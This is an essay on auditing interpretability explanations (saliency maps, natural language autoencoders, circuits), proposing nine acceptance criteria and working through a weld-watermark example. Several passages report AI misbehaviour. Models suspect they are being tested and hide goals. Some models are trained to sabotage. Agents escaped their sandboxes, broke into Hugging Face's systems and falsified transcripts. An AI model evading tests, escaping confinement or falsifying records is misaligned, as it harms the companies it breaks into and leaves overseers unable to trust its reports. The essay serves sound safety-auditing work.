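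A finding can pass every comparison with a randomized network and still be wrong. The circuits through A and B could both pass, though each omits half of the mechanism. A trained model may also encode sentiment without using it for the behaviour under study. Nor can comparison with a random network show whether a feature is specific to the audited model, since any model trained on English might have a feature for legal language. An auditor who suspects that fine-tuning gave a model a hidden goal would learn more by comparing it with the model before fine-tuning. The paper also recommends other comparisons, such as with partly trained versions of the network or networks with only one block randomized.

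One objection is that these failures belong to particular methods and better methods will fix them. The paper replies that many fixes so far, including random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. It exempts exploratory work, where the aim is to generate hypotheses rather than test them.

### Descriptions written in plain English

Some newer methods turn a model's internal activity directly into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to do this at Anthropic. The first reads an activation vector $h$ and describes it in words. The second sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the vector. If its attempt is $\hat{h}$ and the average vector is $\bar{h}$, the score is

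$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a plain-language account of the work, defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction. Fluency isn't part of that definition.

The fluency comes largely from the start of training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, reaching a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8, but the descriptions kept the summaries' style of short paragraphs with bold headings. Without the summaries, some early runs degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. Readers can therefore learn little about the activity from the tidy format,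 much as the outlines in a Guided Backpropagation map come largely from the photograph.

During training, the descriptions became better at revealing facts that the researchers expected the activity to contain, although some gains were small (from 83 to 86% on one classification test). Over the same period, the writing got steadily worse. Someone choosing between versions from the same training run by their prose would therefore tend to pick an earlier, less informative one.

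Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also rewrote finished descriptions. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French hardly affected reconstruction. Making them more coherent made reconstruction substantially worse, because removing contradictory claims also removed some information. The coherence rewrite is the closest parallel to cleaning up a saliency map, and in this case they measured the damage.

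But the conflict may depend on how the model is trained. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed a logarithm from the training reward in informal experiments, the descriptions were much better written and more coherent at the same reconstruction score. However, training was slower, and results on one kind of test were slightly worse. As with saliency methods, the relationship within one family of variants may not hold across families.

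A description can score well on reconstruction and still contain false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that didn't appear in the text. False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about general themes were more often right than claims about details, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of nearby words were more reliable. Deleting true claims damaged reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors.

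In defence of the method, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they read the descriptions for themes and check the resulting hypotheses in other ways. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training examples that paired translated English prompts with untranslated replies. In another test, the descriptions suggested that the model was planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted the edit back into activity and added it to the model's own activity. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

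They had no such direct check on whether the model privately suspected it was being tested, so they looked for signs of suspicion in descriptions from 50 random points in each transcript. They found such signs in 4% of transcripts from ordinary coding sessions, and in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never voiced suspicion. Making the test prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations they tried. This is good evidence that the descriptions track something real, but the rates don't measure how strongly the model believed it was being tested. On a blackmail test, the descriptions showed suspicion less often than the model's written reasoning did.

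The model that writes the descriptions could also infer things that the activity doesn't contain. A sparse autoencoder is less able to do this because it is a much simpler calculation. Yet when AI agents investigated why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did, sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help, while text descriptions let the agents find the cause even without the training data.

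Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how networks work, towards research that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of this work is monitoring that inspects a model's internal activity directly. Using written descriptions for this on a large scale takes a lot of computation. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it infeasible to describe the activity at every token during a production run of reinforcement learning.

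Such monitoring is becoming more necessary because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. When a model writes less about its reasoning, it is harder to check a fluent description against the model's own account.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly and measuring progress empirically. If researchers keep the methods that solve such problems, neat labels and readable diagrams should count for less. But a method can be useful without being faithful, like Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary word-highlighter.

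## What should a safety audit require before it accepts an explanation?

In 2026, safety audits use explanations of a model's inner workings as supporting evidence. In its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), Anthropic wrote that it did not yet understand its models' internal states well enough to judge a model by studying it in isolation. It therefore combined evidence that included the model's measured capabilities, its training and its continuity with earlier models. Two months later, in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic presented arguments about what recent models were capable of hiding, then mentioned a "limited amount" of research into those models' internals as further reassurance.

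Anthropic also used interpretability to improve other tests. A model might behave well only because it recognises a test, so the company adjusted the model's internal activity to suppress features that could lead it to believe it was being tested. The company ran most of its important evaluations with and without this adjustment. The method depends on correct feature labels, since adjusting a mislabelled feature would suppress something else.

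One of the main claims in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report was that its alignment assessment, which drew partly on interpretability, had found no evidence of dangerous goals. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR agrees with that claim and does not criticise the interpretability work separately. But METR objects that Anthropic never specified how much misaligned behaviour, or what kind, would have counted as evidence of such goals. It is also uncertain whether the assessment would catch a model hiding its goals.

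An investigation can also omit interpretability entirely. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's 91-page report on the incident and OpenAI's 51-page report, and found no use of the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic" in either. This search could miss an analysis described in other terms, but the investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents wrote and did. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

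### What the rules ask of an explanation

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) quotes the parts of the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems that concern explanations. Providers must document "the general logic of the AI system" and assess the technical measures that help people interpret its outputs. People subject to certain automated decisions have a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role. None of these passages sets a test for whether an explanation is faithful to the model. An explanation can be clear and meaningful to its reader and still be wrong about the model, so a crisp but unfaithful heat map might seem to comply.

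Safety standards for self-driving cars may require more than a saliency map. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi et al., 2026) extracts the requirements for explanations from four safety publications. One of them, ISO/PAS 8800:2024, treats explainability as a safety-related property and requires an analysis of chains of cause and effect. Priyadershi et al. interpret this as requiring evidence from interventions, in which someone changes the supposed cause and observes the effect. They acknowledge that this is their own reading, since the standards describe outcomes without prescribing methods.

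*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) grades the evidence for claims and offers a checklist for circuits. A language model reads the written explanation and checks whether it gives explicit evidence for each item. This quickly finds missing controls, but a well-written explanation could pass by describing a control that was too weak to reveal anything.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the groundwork for auditing is still missing because companies don't make structured, standardised claims that others could cleanly verify or falsify. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its case as numbered claims, including that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely given the alignment assessment. Numbering makes an argument easier to follow, but an auditor also needs to know which result would refute each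 claim.

### Nine acceptance criteria

The table lists nine proposed criteria for accepting an explanation as evidence of safety. The thresholds are judgement calls. An auditor should set them before testing starts, based on how much harm a mistake could do.

| Requirement | Test | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim | Write down what the explanation should show, for which model version and which inputs | A second person can name a result that would refute it |
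| Fix the variant | Record the method, settings and display steps before making any map, or disclose every variant tried | The submitted map matches the record |
| Submit the raw scores | Rebuild the picture from the signed scores and the processing log | The auditor gets the same picture |
| Beat the controls | Score the map, several model-independent controls and a map from a randomized model on the same images | The map's advantage over every control exceeds a stated margin, allowing for sampling error |
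| Recover planted features | Train copies of the model that use bold marks, copies that use faint marks and copies that ignore a decoy | The method finds most of the marks, including the faint ones, and rarely highlights a decoy |
| Predict interventions | Log a prediction, then change the input in at least two ways | Changing the top-ranked regions affects the output more than random masks of the same size and shape |
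| Stay stable | Repeat the analysis with other seeds and reasonable settings | At least 90% of the runs support the same claim |
| Show ordinary cases | Let the auditor draw the examples at random | The developer shows the whole sample, including failures, with an error rate |
| Score before looking | Finish the tests before anyone sees the pictures | Timestamps show that the scores came first |

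A usable claim might be that no region outside the weld accounts for more than 10% of a network's score for "faulty weld". The claim specifies each region's contribution to the score because a map of the score's sensitivity to small changes can rank the same inputs in the opposite order. The claim should also name the version of the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, recommends repeating earlier analyses after developers fine-tune the model or change the interpretability software.

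Developers should fix the variant in advance because the designers of several saliency methods set noise levels and blurs by eye. They may still need to try some settings before they know which make sense. If they disclose all 20 variants they tried, the auditor can treat the submitted map as the best of 20 and test it on new images. Like the original files that microscopy journals ask for, the raw scores and processing log show what the display removed.

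Software can score a map before anyone looks at it, so testing first adds almost no work. Mahale went further and drafted two abstracts before running the main experiment, one for each possible result, so that neither could be presented as a surprise. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report suggests reserving some assessment techniques that nobody may use to improve the model. An auditor could reserve some tests of explanations in the same way.

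### Controls as crisp as the map

Random dots, an edge filter and a central blob are useful controls, but they differ from a real map in how concentrated and connected their scores are. Some deletion tests reward connected regions, so a map might beat these controls because of its shape. A map that the same variant made for a different image is a stronger control, because it is just as crisp on average. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) similarly tests whether audit reports written by language models rely on internal evidence from another case.

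As a further control, the auditor makes a map from a copy of the network with random weights and scores it as an explanation of the real network. If the method mostly redraws the photograph, the maps from the two networks will score about the same. The usual randomization test only checks whether the map changes, so a method that draws random dots passes it. That method would fail this version because its maps score no better than the other controls. But a map from the random copy may rightly highlight the only object in a picture, so the test images should contain at least two regions that the real network could have used.

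Suppose there are $n$ test images. For each image, subtract the control's faithfulness score from the map's. If these differences have a mean of $\bar d_c$ and a standard deviation of $s_c$ for control $c$, the map passes when

$$\bar d_c - 1.96\,\frac{s_c}{\sqrt n} > \delta \quad \text{for every control } c$$

The left-hand side is the lower end of a 95% interval, and $\delta$ is the margin chosen in advance. The map has to beat every control, so adding controls can only make the test harder, and the auditor doesn't need to correct for the number of comparisons. That correction matters when any one of many tests can produce a finding, as in the scan of the dead salmon.

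Planted features test whether a method would find a problem if there were one. Faint marks matter most, because people can spot bold ones unaided. All five methods tested by Zhou and colleagues missed planted cues in bird photographs. Decoys test whether a method highlights features the network doesn't use. If a bold mark appears at random and the network doesn't use it, a faithful map should not highlight it, but a method that traces edges will. For both kinds of mark, the auditor first has to remove the mark and check whether the predictions change, to confirm whether the network uses it.

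Anthropic has tested its audits of language models in a similar way. In one exercise, an automated audit caught planted quirks in a version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 in 7 out of 10 cases. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 35 to 93%. In another exercise, a human working with an AI agent identified all three models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and didn't flag the two benign ones. These exercises tested entire audits, but the same design would work for a single explanation. A method would have to find 29 out of 29 planted features to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 10% of them.

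In the intervention test, the developer commits to a prediction. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes this for the people who approve AI systems, who would log a timestamped prediction of what a change will do. An expert would then compare the prediction with the outcome. For a saliency map, the prediction could be that replacing three regions will lower the score by at least 1. The auditor should change the image in two ways, for instance by blurring the regions and filling them in from their neighbours, because the filling method alone can reverse the ranking of two attribution methods.

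### Would a second analyst agree?

"An audit means two auditors reach the same conclusion," Mahale writes. *Explanation Multiplicity* tests whether that happens with circuits, using GPT-2 small and the task of working out which person in a sentence receives something. Mahale varied seven choices an analyst has to make, including how to search for the circuit, how to disable a component and how to measure the result. Every option came from a published implementation.

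Mahale ran 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file under the AI Act, describing which layers contributed most and how many components took part. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the combinations, was that many components in the early layers were responsible. The next most common, from 28.5%, was that a few components in the late layers were responsible.

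If $n_c$ of $N$ analyses support statement $c$, Mahale's two measures are

$$\pi^* = \max_c \frac{n_c}{N}, \qquad F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

$\pi^*$ is the share of analyses that support the most common statement, and $F$ is the chance that two analyses disagree. Suppose a network relies on a watermark according to eight of ten analyses and on the background according to the other two. Then $\pi^*$ is 0.8 and $F$ is 0.36, so two analyses would still disagree more than a third of the time. Mahale would accept a statement for filing only if $\pi^*$ is at least $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a tolerance set in advance. The circuits failed even at the loosest tolerance considered, 0.20.

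The 73.2% figure probably overstates the problem for analysts who agree on how large a circuit should be. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored size in the statements, the disagreement fell to 27.1%. At a fixed size, the circuits were also more consistent than random ones. More than half of the combinations produced no circuit, and one metric accounted for 52% of the rest. The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale says the results support no conclusions about larger models.

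The study gives good reason to vary more than the random seed, which chose the example sentences. Holding the seed fixed lowered the disagreement only from 73.2% to 73.1%, so an analyst who only repeated the analysis with new seeds would have missed nearly all of the instability. Fixing the metric lowered the disagreement most, but only to 59.4%.

Vague or irrelevant explanations can also easily be stable. All the circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement, partly because a circuit that large touches nearly every component. A central blob is perfectly stable too. So an audit should require an explanation to both pass the stability test and beat the controls.

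Random sampling helps detect methods that work on the examples in a figure but fail on most others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends that experts check a sample of automatically generated explanations without knowing whether each one was randomly selected, had raised an automated flag or had already passed other checks. It also recommends reporting an estimated error rate with every automated finding. If experts find no errors in 59 randomly chosen cases, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 5%.

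### Using saliency cards

An existing format could hold much of this information. Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Cards*, propose a short standard document for each saliency method. They reviewed 25 papers on methods and 33 evaluations, and identified ten attributes that users should consider:

| Part of the card | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Methodology | Determinism, dependence on settings, access to the model, computing cost, simplicity of the underlying idea |
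| Sensitivity | Response to changes in the input, the label and the model |
| Perceptibility | Minimality, and whether the visible signal matches the scores |

Minimality means highlighting few unnecessary features, so it is close to crispness. The card lists it separately from the three kinds of sensitivity, which makes it harder to mistake a clean map for a faithful one. A card can also include warnings about settings before anyone makes a map. For example, Boggust and colleagues point out that Integrated Gradients with a black baseline could miss a fracture in an X-ray, because black pixels can mark the break.

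In interviews with nine people, the eight who had used saliency methods all said they had chosen methods for their popularity in earlier work, and two also mentioned ease of implementation. After discussing the attributes, only two of the nine considered minimality essential, while six of the eight experienced users considered sensitivity to the model essential. These answers count against the idea that users consciously pick the cleanest map. But people may not notice how much appearance influences them, and a method may have become popular partly because earlier users liked its pictures.

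A saliency card describes a method in general, but an audit concerns one claim about one model. The developer could attach to the card an audit sheet that lists the claim, the model version, the variants tried, the test results and the location of the raw scores. The auditor could then learn from the card which faults to expect and use the sheet to check whether they affected this explanation.

### Leads need less proof than safety claims

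Most explanations in an investigation are leads, and requiring each one to meet nine criteria would slow the work for little benefit. If a map suggests that a network uses a watermark, a researcher can cover the watermark and see whether the prediction changes. If the map was wrong, the researcher has lost an hour. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, similarly says that interpretability findings about language models can suggest tests of whether a safeguard works more widely, but do not certify that a model is safe.

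If an explanation is used only as a lead for further investigation, it is enough to keep the raw scores and settings. Preferably, the developer should also compare the map with the output of an edge filter, to avoid wasting time on a map that only traces outlines in the photograph. If the lead later becomes part of a safety argument, the developer should test it on new images, because the original ones may have suggested it by chance.

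The full criteria matter most when a developer uses an explanation to argue that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a network relies on a hidden shortcut, and a map shows no sign of one. If the method finds 90% of such shortcuts and never raises a false alarm, the chance falls to about 2%. If it finds only 20% of them, the chance falls to about 17%, so the clean map is almost no evidence that the shortcut is absent. Similarly, if researchers report that they looked inside a language model and found no dangerous goals, how reassuring that is depends on how often their methods find such goals when they exist.

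### A watermark in the corner

Suppose a manufacturer wants to use a network that classifies photographs of welds as sound or faulty. Most of the photographs of faulty welds in the training data came from an inspection firm that prints a pale watermark in the corner. The manufacturer claims that no region outside the weld accounts for more than 10% of the "faulty" score. The numbers in this example are invented.

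The manufacturer submits a Guided Backpropagation map with the low scores removed. It shows a neat outline of the weld and nothing in the corner. The auditor tests it alongside an Integrated Gradients map whose baseline matches the background. The second map is speckled all over, and a viewer could easily dismiss the slightly denser specks in the corner as noise.

The auditor divides each photograph into 49 cells, fills in one cell at a time from its surroundings and records the change in the network's score. A map's faithfulness score is the rank correlation between its cell scores and these changes. For the planted features, the auditor retrains 90 copies of the network: 30 that use a bold mark, 30 that use a faint one and 30 that ignore a bold decoy. A method counts as finding or highlighting a mark if the mark's cell is among the three it ranks highest.

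| Test | Pass condition | Crisp map | Noisy map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest advantage over any control, 400 photographs | Interval above 0.05 | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.03) | 0.12 (0.10 to 0.14) |
| Bold marks found | Interval above 70% | 27 of 30 (73 to 98%) | 29 of 30 (83 to 100%) |
| Faint marks found | Interval above 70% | 6 of 30 (8 to 39%) | 27 of 30 (73 to 98%) |
| Decoys highlighted | Interval below 30% | 26 of 30 (69 to 96%) | 3 of 30 (2 to 27%) |
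| Extra fall in score compared with random masks, smaller result of two filling methods | Interval above 0.5 | 0.1 (−0.1 to 0.3) | 1.3 (1.1 to 1.5) |
| Runs that support the same claim | At least 90% | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The crisp map passes two of the six tests and scores better than the noisy map on stability. It highlights the bold marks because they have strong edges, but it highlights the decoys for the same reason. Of the controls, it most resembles the map from the network with random weights, which shows nearly the same outline of the weld. An auditor who had tested only bold marks and stability would have accepted the crisp map.

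The noisy map passes all six tests. If the developer has also met the documentation requirements, the auditor can accept the map as evidence that the manufacturer's claim is false. In an average photograph of a faulty weld, the map's scores add up to 5.0, and the corner with the watermark accounts for 1.5, or 30%. Painting over the watermark lowers the network's score by 1.4, close to the 1.5 the map predicts. The network fails the audit because its score depends partly on the watermark.

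An auditor who already suspected the watermark could have painted over it and skipped the maps. When a direct experiment can answer the question, it is usually better evidence than any explanation. The tested map is useful for cases the auditor hasn't tested, such as thousands of other photographs in which the network may use a shortcut nobody suspects.

### Cost and access

The amount of computation needed to meet the criteria would vary widely between models. In the weld example, the auditor runs the network 19,600 times to fill in 49 cells in each of 400 photographs, but can reuse the results for every map and control. Retraining the 90 copies takes the most computation. This is feasible for a small image network, and applied researchers already run some of the less demanding tests. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated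 Data*, trained a network of 298,470 parameters to recognise hand signs on a phone. They checked its Grad-CAM maps with deletion, insertion and weight-randomization tests.

Nobody could retrain the largest language models 90 times for an audit. Anthropic ran its exercises with planted misalignment on weaker models than the one it was assessing, and hopes to do similar work on more capable models. An auditor could accept results from a smaller, related model, as long as they state in the report that the results might not apply to the model being audited. If there are only a few planted cases, the auditor should also report the resulting wide uncertainty interval.

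Outside auditors often have too little access to run these tests. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. The evaluators in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had more access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. According to Henry, the investigators of the Hugging Face incident could not query the main model involved.

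An auditor who can only send inputs and receive scores can still run the intervention test. For the other criteria, the developer could first submit a fixed record of the method and settings. The auditor would then send test images the developer had never seen, and the developer would return the raw scores. A determined developer could still cheat, but couldn't choose the settings or the photographs after seeing the maps. If even this is impossible, the audit should describe the explanation as the developer's assertion and give it no weight as independent evidence.

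### Disputed metrics, gaming and useful tools

Boggust and colleagues object to treating evaluations as tests that every saliency method should pass, because every map simplifies the model and people need different things from maps. One interviewee, a computational biologist, wanted minimal maps because colleagues had to interpret long sequences of amino acids. Another, who designs saliency methods, avoided minimal maps for fear of missing a feature the model used.

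This is a good argument against certifying methods once and for all, but a much weaker one against testing a particular claim. A map that looks the same for every class might still be acceptable if the claim is about where a network responds in a photograph, but not if it is about why the network chose "faulty" over "sound". An auditor who writes down the claim first knows which kind of sensitivity to test.

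Researchers also disagree about how to measure faithfulness, and individual metrics can be unreliable. An auditor can use two tests with different weaknesses, such as planted features and interventions. Planted features are artificial, but the correct answer is known in advance. Interventions test the real model but may produce images unlike those it was trained on. If the two tests conflict, the auditor should record the result as inconclusive instead of averaging the scores.

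Developers could game any published criterion by tuning a method to find the kinds of marks that auditors usually plant, just as researchers have built maps to score well on the insertion test. Auditors can make this harder by keeping the marks secret and changing them for each audit. They should also count how many times a developer tries to pass. If a useless method has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a developer who can make ten independent attempts has about a 40% chance of getting it accepted.

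Strict criteria will also reject some good explanations. If a faithful method has a 95% chance of passing each of five independent statistical tests, it will fail at least one of them 23% of the time. Developers should therefore be able to retest on new images, with the earlier failure kept on record. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes false confidence as more dangerous than excessive caution, which supports strict thresholds for claims of safety. Researchers can still use a rejected method to find leads. The noisy map of the weld would have been useful for that even if it had missed half of the faint marks.
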